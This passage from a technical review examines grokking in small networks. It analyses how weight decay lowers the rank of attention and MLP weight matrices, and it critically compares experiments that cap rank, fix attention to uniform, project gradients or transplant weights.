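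Mehendale and Chopra count how many singular directions are needed to hold 99% of the sum of a matrix's squared singular values at the end of training. For example, if the singular values are 10, 1 and 0.5, their squares are 100, 1 and 0.25. The first direction holds 98.8% of the total and the first two hold 99.8%, so the count is 2. Unlike the output count, this number depends only on the weights, not on how the network uses them.

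| Matrix | Most possible | Grokked (14 runs) | Memorising, decay 1.0 (1 run) | Memorising, decay 0.3 (3 runs) | Memorising, decay 0.1 (3 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W_E | 97 | 30 | 42 | 34–37 | 43–44 |
| W_Q | 32 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| W_K | 32 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 18–19 |
| W_V | 32 | 24 | 30 | 30–31 | 31 |
| W_O | 128 | 21 | 42 | 43 | 50–52 |
| W_in | 128 | 18 | 68 | 73–77 | 81–84 |
| W_out | 128 | 12 | 62 | 61–65 | 78–79 |
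| W_U | 98 | 24 | 62 | 62–65 | 72–73 |

W_Q has four directions in every run, and so does W_K except at the weakest decay. Low rank in these two matrices is therefore not evidence that a network has generalised. The MLP matrices differ clearly between grokked and memorising runs. The grokked networks have about a quarter as many directions in W_in as the memorising run at the same decay, and a fifth as many in W_out. They have half as many in W_O and four-fifths as many in W_V.

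The MLP matrices also end with fewer directions than W_V and W_O. W_in has 18 and W_O has 21, which is a small difference given that runs vary by four or five directions. If the count covers 95% of the squared singular values instead of 99%, both have 13. This similarity makes sense because W_in reads from almost the same directions that W_O writes to. W_out has clearly fewer directions than W_O at both thresholds.

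The figure for W_V is harder to compare with the others. Its maximum of 32 implies that Mehendale and Chopra stacked the four heads' 128 × 32 blocks vertically. But each head has its own 32 coordinates, unrelated to those of the other heads. If all four heads extracted the same six directions from the residual stream, the stack could have a rank of 24, although the same blocks placed side by side would have a rank of only 6. The count of 24 may therefore greatly overstate how many directions attention extracts.

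Weights can also keep directions the network hardly uses, as the embedding matrix W_E does. By this count, the grokked embeddings have 30 directions, not many fewer than the memorising ones, yet about 8 are enough to preserve test accuracy.

Only one memorising run had the normal weight decay, so a comparison of final values alone would be fragile. Mehendale and Chopra also compared runs at the same training step. At step 12,500, 20 of the 29 networks that eventually grokked had passed their onset, and they averaged 32 directions in W_in. The other nine averaged 72, and the run that never grokked had 86. For W_out, the figures were 24, 62 and 70. At step 5,000, before any network had generalised, the networks that later grokked and the one that never did had nearly the same count for W_in (74 and 75). So the low rank of the MLP matrices comes with the transition and isn't just a product of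 longer training. There is no such comparison for the attention projections.

### Why each head needs only one query direction

Mehendale and Chopra attribute the four directions in W_Q and W_K to the architecture. The network gives its answer at "=", so only the query from that position affects the output. Because the network has only one layer and "=" is always in the same place, W_Q receives the same vector there for every pair of numbers.

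Call that vector x, and the vector at position j of a given input y_j. Apart from a constant scaling factor, one head's attention score for position j is

score_j = (x W_Q) · (y_j W_K)

The gradient for W_Q adds up a contribution from every training pair. Each contribution is a column times a row. The column is always x, and only the row depends on the pair. If x is (1, 2) and two pairs contribute the rows (3, 1) and (0, 4), the total is the column (1, 2) times the row (3, 5):

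| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Row 2 | 6 | 10 |

The second row is twice the first, so the matrix has rank 1. Adding more pairs changes the numbers but not the rank. The same holds for W_K, whose gradient is the product of a column that depends on the training pairs and the row x W_Q, which all pairs share.

Rank-one updates could build up a matrix of higher rank if their directions changed a lot during training, and the random starting weights already have full rank. Weight decay removes both old updates and starting weights. At the normal decay, almost nothing remains of the starting weights after 25,000 steps, so each of the four heads keeps one direction, for a total of four. At a decay of 0.1, about 8% of each starting weight remains, and Mehendale and Chopra use this to explain the 18–19 directions in W_K. They don't explain why W_Q has only four in the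 same runs. Its learned part may be larger relative to what remains of the starting weights.

Even four directions are more than the task requires. In the grokked networks, two or three directions of W_Q were usually enough to keep 99% of the test accuracy. A head whose queries are zero attends evenly to all three tokens, and one or two of the heads could probably attend this way without much harm.

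This argument doesn't apply to Dyck-1 or SCAN. The Dyck-1 network outputs a depth at each of 24 positions, so the query at every position matters. Opening and closing brackets have different vectors, and in the second layer the vectors also depend on the earlier brackets. SCAN uses queries from positions in both the command and the action sequence. The contributions to the gradient therefore have different columns. If the second pair in the example had the column (1, 0) instead of (1, 2), the total would be a rank-2 matrix with rows (3, 5) and (6, 2).

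So the nearly rank-one W_Q that Xu found on Dyck-1 needs another explanation, and grokking is one candidate. *Spectral Edge Dynamics (2026)* reports that the ratio of the largest singular value to the second largest rose to around 1,000 on Dyck-1 and around 10 on SCAN in the six runs that grokked, and stayed flat in the six that didn't. But only the runs that grokked had weight decay, so decay alone could have caused the large ratio, and theory gives a good reason to expect that in attention.

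### Weight decay on two matrices that multiply each other

The attention scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through their product, and a head's output depends on W_V and W_O only through theirs. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) argue in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* that this makes weight decay favour low-rank products.

An example with single numbers shows why. Suppose a network needs a × b = 4, and the penalty for large weights is half the sum of their squares. The penalty is 8.5 if a = 4 and b = 1, but only 4 if a = b = 2. An equal split always gives the smallest penalty, which equals the size of the product. Penalizing the squares of the two factors therefore amounts to penalizing the size of their product, not its square.

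For matrices, the same reasoning applies to each singular direction of the product. A singular value of 3 adds the smallest penalty, 3, when each factor has a singular value of √3. The minimum total penalty is the sum of the product's singular values, known as its nuclear norm. The table compares this with ordinary decay on a single matrix that replaces the product.

| Singular values | Decay on one matrix (half the sum of squares) | Decay on two factors (sum of singular values) |
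|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 and 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 and 0 | 8 | 4 |

For a given sum of singular values, weight decay on a single matrix penalizes uneven values more than even ones, so it tends to spread them out. When the matrix is instead a product of two matrices that are each decayed, the minimum penalty depends only on the sum, so the network can concentrate the whole sum in one direction without increasing the penalty.

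The two penalties also treat small singular values differently. The squared penalty shrinks each singular value in proportion to its size, so its effect fades as the value approaches zero. The nuclear norm pushes all singular values down equally hard, whatever their size, and can remove a direction completely. Kobayashi and colleagues work this out for a network with two matrices and no nonlinearity, trained with squared error on uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. If the singular values that best fit the data are 3, 1 and 0.3 and the penalty strength is 0.5, the product of the two matrices ends up with singular values of 2.5, 0.5 and 0. A single matrix would end up with 2, 0.67 and 0.2 and so still have rank 3.

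Kobayashi and colleagues prove that a squared penalty on two matrices gives the same local minima as a nuclear norm penalty on their product, within the rank that the matrices allow. This holds for any differentiable loss that depends on the matrices only through their product. They also prove that the two penalties converge to each other exponentially fast during training, long before the network settles, as long as the weights stay bounded. The main proof assumes gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The grokking experiments use AdamW, which rescales the gradient but not the weight decay, so the match between the penalties is probably only approximate there.

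This argument applies whether or not the network generalises, so weight decay should push attention towards low rank in a memorising network too. Xu's controls can't show whether it does, because they were trained without decay.

Low rank isn't necessarily an improvement, either. In experiments with language models, Kobayashi and colleagues found that losing rank could hurt performance, and that setting weight decay for the attention layers separately from the rest had advantages.

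### What the nonlinearity in the MLP changes

The theorems don't cover W_in and W_out, because ReLU sits between them. In attention, a network can mix the 32 coordinates of a head's queries in any reversible way and undo the mixing in its keys without changing the scores. This freedom allows each singular direction to be split equally between the two factors. ReLU acts on each hidden unit separately, so mixing the units before it usually changes the result.

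Rescaling a single hidden unit is still possible. If its incoming weights have a length of 4 and its outgoing weights a length of 1, halving the incoming weights and doubling the outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged and lowers the sum of squares from 17 to 8. Decay therefore penalises the product of the two lengths, added up over the hidden units. This favours fewer or weaker hidden units, which is not the same as favouring fewer singular directions. Nanda and colleagues' grokked network used at least 433 of its 512 hidden units, but its answers depended on only ten directions in them.

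Mehendale and Chopra's plain MLPs show how different the effect of decay can be. These networks have a squaring function between their two matrices, and stronger decay left the first matrix with a higher effective rank:

| Weight decay (cross-entropy loss) | Final effective rank, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71 |
| 0.03 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 116 |

The networks trained with mean-squared error show the same trend, with effective rank rising from 99 without decay to 117 at a decay of 0.1. Mehendale and Chopra find that, late in training, the strongest 65 of the 128 directions grow by about half while the other 63 stay about the same size, and that decay limits this growth. The result fits the penalty on a single matrix, which is larger when the singular values are uneven. Decay of 0.3 or more was far too strong and had the opposite effect, shrinking the weights to almost nothing and reducing the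 effective rank to 1. The cross-entropy networks learned nothing at these settings.

The transformer has no layer normalisation, so despite the ReLU, each MLP matrix directly multiplies a matrix outside the MLP: W_in multiplies W_O, and W_out multiplies W_U. The nuclear-norm argument should therefore apply at least roughly to these pairs, although each matrix also handles vectors that come by other routes.

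But the memorising transformers have the same pairs of matrices, and they kept more than 60 directions in W_in, W_out and W_U. Decay evidently can't remove directions that a network still needs to fit its training data. Most plausibly, decay pushes the weights towards low rank in every run, and grokking determines how far the rank can fall, because adding by a rule takes fewer directions than storing thousands of answers. That would also explain why W_O ends with half as many directions in the grokked networks as in the memorising ones, while W_Q and W_K, which need only one direction per head in either case, end with the same number in both.

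### Low rank without grokking in a language model

Language models offer a test of how weight decay affects attention without grokking. They typically see each text about once, so there is no long period between fitting the training data and generalising. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained 11 versions of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on 30 billion tokens of text, varying only the weight decay, from 0 to 1.0.

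For each attention head, Han and colleagues measured what fraction of the singular values, starting with the largest, makes up 95% of their sum. They did this for the product of the query and key matrices and for the product of the value and output matrices. Stronger weight decay lowered the rank of both. At a weight decay of 1.0, the query–key product had lost about half its rank, while the value–output product was still close to full rank. At the usual setting of 0.1, both were nearly full rank.

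These results support the theory, since only the weight decay varied. They also show that the effect of decay can be weak at ordinary settings, contrary to what Kobayashi and colleagues observed. The fully trained OLMo-2-1B saw far more text and also has attention matrices of nearly full rank, so too little training isn't the explanation. The grokking experiments use much stronger decay. A setting of 1.0 removes at most 0.04% of a weight per step in Han and colleagues' OLMo models, compared with 0.1% in Mehendale and Chopra's transformer.

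Xu's evidence includes the singular values of W_Q and W_K but not those of W_V and W_O. Because the query–key product is more sensitive to decay, W_Q and W_K are the matrices in which decay alone is most likely to lower the rank. It is unclear why they are more sensitive. Value and output matrices may have to carry more varied information, so that losing any of their directions would raise the loss more.

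### Low-rank learning in MLPs

Low-rank change isn't specific to attention. In *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, Alec Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) found it in networks without attention. When an MLP has few outputs and a smooth activation function, most of the change in each weight matrix stays within a small set of directions. There are about twice as many of these directions as outputs, and the starting weights and first gradient determine which ones they are.

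In one experiment, networks with 32 inputs learned to sort synthetic data into four classes. Most of the other 24 directions in the first layer barely moved with smooth activation functions, such as ELU and GELU, but moved noticeably more with ReLU and its variants. The pattern also held approximately for deeper networks, cross-entropy loss and the Adam optimiser, although Adam weakened it.

The directions matter as well as their number. On Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes of clothing, Xu and colleagues trained a network whose inner layers had only 20 dimensions instead of 784. It matched the full network's test accuracy when it started in the predicted directions, but did much worse when it started in random ones.

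The theory doesn't explain the low rank of W_in and W_out in the grokked transformer. Xu and colleagues' theorem covers a two-layer network trained with squared error, with small starting weights and a fixed second layer, and it requires fewer than half as many outputs as inputs. The transformer uses ReLU and produces 98 scores from vectors of 128 numbers, which is too many outputs. Mehendale and Chopra's plain MLPs just miss the condition, because their 97 outputs are exactly half of their 194 inputs. In those networks, replacing ReLU with the smooth GELU barely changed the final effective rank, from 81 to 79.

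Dyck-1 does meet the condition on size, because the network chooses among 13 depths (0 to 12) and has a width of 128. If its MLP has a smooth nonlinearity, the MLP's weights might change mostly within about 26 directions. That would be compatible with the low PC1 share that Xu reports for the MLP, since a matrix can follow a winding path even if every change along it has low rank.

### When the rank falls

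If low rank caused grokking, the rank should fall before test accuracy rises. Mehendale and Chopra tracked the effective rank of W_in to test this. At the normal weight decay, the rank first drops to about 60% of its starting value as decay erases the random starting weights. This happens by about step 4,000, whether or not the network later groks, so they examine only later steps.

In the networks that grok, the effective rank then falls by another 60%. It falls fastest about 900 steps after the onset of grokking (95% test accuracy), and this lag is similar whether the onset comes at step 6,500 or 21,000. Memorisation can't determine the timing, because every network had fitted its training pairs by step 250. In the runs that only memorise, the effective rank falls by only 15–23% after step 4,000, and never as fast.

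The fall begins well before its steepest point, on average about 1,900 steps before the onset. Test accuracy is already rising by then. It averages 34% and has passed 10% in 28 of the 29 runs. Around 63% of the fall comes after the onset. This order is evidence against low rank as the trigger for grokking, although only experiments that impose a low rank on the network can test the causal claim directly.

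Weight decay may explain why the effective rank falls later than the output count. The output count of W_in is halfway through its fall about 860 steps before the onset and about 1,770 steps before the effective rank falls fastest. If the network stops using a direction and the gradient along it vanishes, decay alone shrinks that direction to 17% of its size in 1,770 steps. So the fall in effective rank could be the delayed removal of weights that no longer affect the outputs much.

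Much less information is available on timing for attention. Including the early loss of the starting weights, 27% of the fall in W_O's effective rank comes after the onset, compared with 31% for W_in, 38% for W_out and 62% for W_V. Most of W_V's loss of rank therefore comes after the network has generalised. Mehendale and Chopra give no figures for W_Q and W_K, but these two matrices are probably close to four directions well before the earliest onset, since decay has nearly erased the starting weights by step 4,000 in the networks that grok. In a study without memorising runs, that early drop could easily look like a cause of grokking.

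## What happens when attention or MLP weights are fixed or constrained

A matrix can change a great deal during grokking even if the network could grok without that change. Researchers can test whether a change is necessary by fixing or restricting one part of the network and training the rest. On modular addition, such experiments show that the network can grok without learning W_Q and W_K. They show much less about W_V and W_O, because the clearest experiment trains both.

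### Uniform attention

Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, set every attention score to zero, so that each of the three tokens a, b and "=" always gets a third of the attention. The network otherwise resembles the one Nanda and colleagues studied, but adds layer normalisation. It was trained on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113, with a weight decay of 1.0. All ten seeds reached 100% test accuracy within 20,000 steps.

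W_Q and W_K have no effect on the output of such a network, so they receive no gradient. Generalisation on this task therefore doesn't require these two matrices to reorganise in the way Xu describes for modular arithmetic. The result also shows that the network can generalise with a third of the attention on each number, a point that Hidajat and colleagues' theory does not settle. If attention starts out roughly even, the search for the relevant tokens therefore can't explain the delay with this three-token input.

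W_V and W_O still train, but with equal shares, the four heads together only multiply every token's vector by the same 128 × 128 matrix and average the results. A suitable embedding could supply the multiplied vectors directly, so W_V and W_O add nothing to what the network can compute, though they may affect how fast it learns. The MLP does almost all the nonlinear computation. Yildirim also reports that the successful networks kept over 99% of their test accuracy when only the five strongest frequencies remained in their scores, so they apparently learned the same kind of circuit as networks with ordinary attention.

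Yildirim also claims that uniform attention removes the delay altogether, with training and test accuracy rising together from the start. The evidence for this is weaker, because the published curves show it for only one seed, and the results for all ten seeds give each run's highest accuracy but not when the run reached it. Networks with learned attention took an average of 54,160 steps to generalise at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 7,800 steps at 0.0006. At the higher rate, even the slowest took only 9,400 steps, so they too would have reached 100% within the 20,000 steps that the uniform networks had. The two sets of runs also used different settings for how quickly AdamW updates its running average of gradient sizes. Uniform attention may well speed up generalisation, but these experiments don't show by how much.

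If it does, symmetry is one possible reason. Equal attention, like the ideal pattern in Hidajat and colleagues' KL penalty, lets training on each pair help the model with the same pair in reverse order.

### A task where order matters

To test the role of symmetry, Yildirim used a task that lacks it, in which the model combines two rearrangements of five items. There are 120 possible rearrangements, and the result of combining two usually depends on which comes first. For instance, swapping the first two items and then the second and third gives a different list from doing the swaps in the reverse order.

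Uniform attention didn't noticeably speed up learning on this task. Over five seeds and 100,000 steps, the average peak test accuracy was 99.1% with layer normalisation and 99.7% with a simpler variant. With learned attention and layer normalisation, eight of ten seeds generalised, after about 40,000 steps on average. The lack of a speed-up fits the idea that uniform attention helps on addition because order doesn't matter there.

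However, the accuracy is too high for a network that can't detect order. Yildirim describes uniform attention as forcing the network to treat both orders alike. Only 840 of the 14,400 pairs of rearrangements give the same result in either order. For the rest, such a network can get at most one of (a, b) and (b, a) right, which limits it to about 53% of the table. The networks got 99% of the test pairs right, which is about 69% of the table, so they must have had another way to tell a from b. The most likely one is information about position, which layer normalisation can mix with each symbol's vector before attention averages them.

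Even where order matters, a transformer can generalise without learning where to attend. On addition, the network probably starts out nearly symmetric but still able to use order, so the symmetry explanation is plausible but not certain.

A further experiment shows that attention can learn freely without causing a long delay. Yildirim left attention unrestricted but rescaled the residual stream vectors to length 1 at every stage and limited the size of the output scores. At a learning rate of 0.0001, this cut the average time to generalise on addition from 54,160 steps to 2,480, even without weight decay. Limiting only the output scores left a long delay. As in Singh and colleagues' experiments with layer normalisation, vector length seems to affect the delay more than the attention pattern does.

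This constraint has limits too, because restricting a network helps only when the freedom it has left suits the task. All 20 networks with rescaled vectors and learned attention fitted the training data on the rearrangements, but none generalised. On addition, when Yildirim combined rescaling with uniform attention and a weight decay of 1.0, only six of ten seeds reached 100%.

### Why a rank cap needs a factorised control

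Mehendale and Chopra tested the MLP and the embedding by limiting the rank of W_in or W_E throughout training. To cap a matrix W at rank r, they replaced it with a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, and trained A and B instead. The rank of AB cannot exceed r.

This changes more than the rank, because a product learns differently from a single matrix. Suppose that a weight w is the product of two numbers, a and b. If the loss has gradient g with respect to w and the learning rate is η, gradient descent changes a by −ηgb and b by −ηga. To a good approximation, w then changes by

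Δw = −ηg(a² + b²)

An ordinary weight would change by −ηg. The product ab changes eight times as fast when a = b = 2 and half as fast when a = b = 0.5. AdamW changes these ratios, but factorisation still affects the speed of learning. Weight decay on the two factors also pushes their product towards low rank, as it does for W_Q and W_K.

Mehendale and Chopra therefore also trained control networks with a factorised matrix whose inner dimension was large enough to allow full rank. Comparing a capped network with these controls isolates the effect of the rank cap.

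Their plain MLPs show how misleading the comparison would be without it:

| First layer of the plain MLP | Average onset (95% test accuracy) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix | step 12,483 |
| Factorised, full rank | step 1,667 |
| Factorised, capped at rank 64 | step 2,450 |
| Factorised, capped at rank 32 | step 4,133 |

With a cap of 32, the network seems to grok three times as fast as the ordinary network, but it takes about two and a half times as long as the factorised control. With caps of 16 or below, it didn't grok within 100,000 steps.

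Mehendale and Chopra also reduced the rank of this layer without factorising it, by penalising the sum of its singular values. At step 11,500, the effective rank was 79 with the penalty and 116 without it. The penalty delayed the onset from step 12,700 to step 16,200, and stronger penalties prevented learning entirely.

### Capping W_in and W_E

Factorisation delayed grokking in the transformer. Grokking began on average at step 10,500 in the ordinary network, 14,100 with W_in factorised at full rank and 18,050 with W_E factorised at full rank. Each row below covers five seeds and 25,000 training steps, and the average onset includes only the runs that grokked.

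| Matrix | Largest rank allowed | Runs that grokked | Average onset | Average final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W_in | 128 (control) | 5 | 14,100 | 99.6% |
| W_in | 32 | 5 | 14,350 | 98.4% |
| W_in | 24 | 4 | 16,312 | 95.5% |
| W_in | 16 | 3 | 16,417 | 94.5% |
| W_in | 8 | 1 | 12,500 | 50.6% |
| W_E | 128 (control) | 5 | 18,050 | 100% |
| W_E | 32 | 1 | 15,750 | 31.8% |
| W_E | 24 | 4 | 16,312 | 83.1% |
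| W_E | 16 | 0 | none | 11.9% |
| W_E | 8 | 0 | none | 13.7% |

Capping W_in at 32 directions made no clear difference. Caps of 24 and 16 delayed grokking or kept it from happening in time, even though the finished solution needs only about 13 directions. The runs that failed at these caps had mostly generalised by the end. At a cap of 16, for example, the average final accuracy implies that the two failed runs averaged between 86% and 94%, short of the 95% threshold. Unlike the larger caps, a cap of 8 leaves fewer directions than the finished solution uses.

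Capping the rank of W_E had a larger effect. Only 5 of the 20 capped runs grokked, compared with all five controls. If the cap made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 200 chance that all five controls were among the runs that grokked. The finished embedding needs only about eight directions, so a cap of 32 or 24 can't have prevented grokking by leaving too little room for the final solution. The network may need more directions while it is still settling on frequencies. An embedding of rank 32 can hold the cosines and sines of only 16 of the 48 frequencies at a time.

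Tighter caps on W_E did not consistently produce worse results, however. Four of five runs grokked at rank 24, but only one of five did at the looser cap of 32. With so few runs, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The experiments show that capping W_E hurts, but not the rank at which it starts to hurt.

These results also don't show that the capped networks would never grok. Most of those that failed with a capped W_E ended with a test accuracy of around 15%, about the same as the ordinary networks had 3,000 steps before their onset. Factorising W_E had already delayed the average onset to step 18,050, so some of these runs may have needed more than 25,000 steps.

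Mehendale and Chopra didn't cap any attention matrix, so their results don't show how attention compares with the MLP or the embeddings. The uniform-attention experiment suggests that tight caps on W_Q and W_K would do little harm on modular addition. Caps on W_V and W_O would be more informative. If generalisation depends on these matrices temporarily using many directions as they reorganise, even a cap well above the number they finally use should delay generalisation, as it did for W_in.

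### Projecting the gradient in modular arithmetic

Xu's interventions restrict the direction of learning instead of the rank of a matrix. For modular arithmetic, Xu first trained a network normally and found the two leading directions of movement for each attention projection. With four projections in each of two layers, that makes 16 directions. Xu then trained networks again and, from step 500 onwards, split the gradient g into the part along these directions and the rest:

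new gradient = g_along + (1 − s) × g_rest

At s = 0 nothing changes, and at s = 1 only the part along the 16 directions remains. None of the 12 runs at s = 1 (four operations with three seeds each) grokked. Xu concludes that generalisation needs movement outside the leading directions.

But g is the gradient for all 290,000 weights, and the retained directions contain only attention weights. Under full projection, the embeddings, the MLP and the output layer therefore receive no gradient, and weight decay would shrink them to about 8% of their size over the next 2,500 steps. Such a network would fail no matter where the generalising circuit normally forms. Keeping 16 random directions also prevented grokking, which confirms that full projection is too severe to test any particular set of directions.

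Partial projection at s = 0.75 delayed grokking by 600–800 steps, or 20–25%. Partial projection onto random directions changed the onset by less than 50 steps. Xu takes this difference as evidence that the leading directions have a special role.

AdamW's rescaling of gradients is a simpler explanation for the result with random directions. With this rescaling, cutting a weight's gradient to a quarter at every step leaves its updates almost unchanged. Sixteen random directions out of 290,000 contain almost none of the gradient, so nearly every weight's gradient shrinks by the same factor and AdamW cancels the reduction. The random projection is a poor control because it would have little effect even if the direction of learning mattered greatly.

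The same reasoning applies to the other, partial projection. The embeddings and the MLP have no retained directions, so this projection reduces all their gradients equally, and AdamW again restores the size of their updates. Only attention learns differently, because its gradient keeps its full strength along the leading directions and loses three-quarters of it elsewhere. The 20–25% delay is therefore evidence that attention needs to learn in more than its two leading directions per matrix, but not that attention matters more than the MLP. Testing that would require distorting the MLP's gradient in the same way, relative to its own leading directions, and checking whether the delay was shorter.

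Xu also tried to make grokking happen earlier by pushing the weights every 50 steps in directions that increase the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of two updates matters. The pushes were 50 to 500 times as large as an ordinary gradient step. Neither these nor random pushes of the same size had any effect, and all 27 runs generalised at around step 3,200.

### The same interventions on SCAN and Dyck-1

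Xu retrained networks on SCAN and Dyck-1 from the same starting weights under four conditions. One applied a single large kick along a direction related to the commutator defect, and another repeatedly added noise orthogonal to the gradient. The other two limited learning outside the leading directions, either by projection or by adding a penalty to the loss.

| Intervention | SCAN | Dyck-1 |
|---|---|---|
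| None | steps 9,500–17,500 | about step 2,900 |
| Single kick | no grokking within the budget | about step 1,500 |
| Repeated noise | about step 8,500 | about 40% sooner |
| Projection | about step 28,500 | about step 4,500 |
| Penalty | no grokking within the budget | delayed |

Xu states that noise made SCAN networks grok about 32% faster than the fastest normal run, and that projection made them take 2.3 times as long. These figures don't match the reported step counts. The fastest normal run took 9,500 steps, so grokking in 8,500 steps with noise is only about 11% faster, and the 28,500 steps with projection are three times as many. Both published figures fit a normal run of 12,500 steps, which may be the middle of the three seeds.

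The same preprint contains another set of normal SCAN runs at the same learning rate, which grokked between steps 6,500 and 7,200. The network with added noise was slower than those runs, so the apparent acceleration on SCAN is too uncertain to support a causal claim. The slowdown from projection is large compared with any of these baselines.

On Dyck-1, the kick roughly halved the time to grok. The delay from projection is harder to judge because normal runs with three different seeds took 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500 steps, so 4,500 is well within the ordinary range. Starting from the same weights makes the comparison fairer, but several seeds per condition would be better.

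None of these results shows where the transition happens. The kick and the noise aren't specific to attention or the MLP, and Xu's list of interventions describes the retained directions only as the "learned subspace". How to interpret the projection result depends on which matrices that subspace covers and how strong the projection was. If the projection retained only attention directions and removed everything else, the Dyck-1 network grokked with almost no learning in its embeddings and MLP after the projection began, which would be strong evidence that the transition happens in attention. If the projection was partial, AdamW would have let the MLP learn almost normally, and the result would be weak evidence about location.

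### Freezing and transplanting weights

The most direct test would swap one part of a network between two stages of training. Hidajat and colleagues came close when they froze attention at its ideal pattern, but they designed that pattern themselves. Gopalani and Hu fixed parts of a fully trained transformer and retrained the rest, but they studied a task without grokking.

Mehendale and Chopra transplanted hidden-unit activity, though only between plain MLPs. They fed the hidden activity of one grokked network to the output layer of another that had started from different random weights. Accuracy was 1%, no better than chance. When they first rotated the activity to match the second network, using a rotation fitted on the training pairs, accuracy rose to 96%. The same procedure gave at most 1.4% accuracy when the activity came from a network trained on multiplication or on shuffled answers.

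The two networks had learned the same solution in different coordinates. Moving attention weights from one transformer to another could fail for the same reason, even if both had learned identical rules. Moving weights between checkpoints of the same run largely avoids this problem.

Mehendale and Chopra include one such case. They took the hidden activity of each plain MLP at step 10,000, before its onset, and passed it to that network's finished output layer. Test accuracy was 36%, almost the same as the 37% the networks achieved with their output layers from that step. A finished output layer evidently couldn't make up for an unfinished first layer. Combining a finished first layer with the output layer from step 10,000 would show whether the first layer alone accounts for the improvement.

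The same design would work for a grokking transformer. One could take a checkpoint from the memorising phase, replace either W_V and W_O or the two MLP matrices with their values from the end of training, and measure test accuracy before training further. If only one replacement raised accuracy substantially, that would be much better evidence of where the structural change occurs than a narrow path or a low rank. If neither did, one could replace both together, with and without the final embeddings, since the parts may work only in combination.
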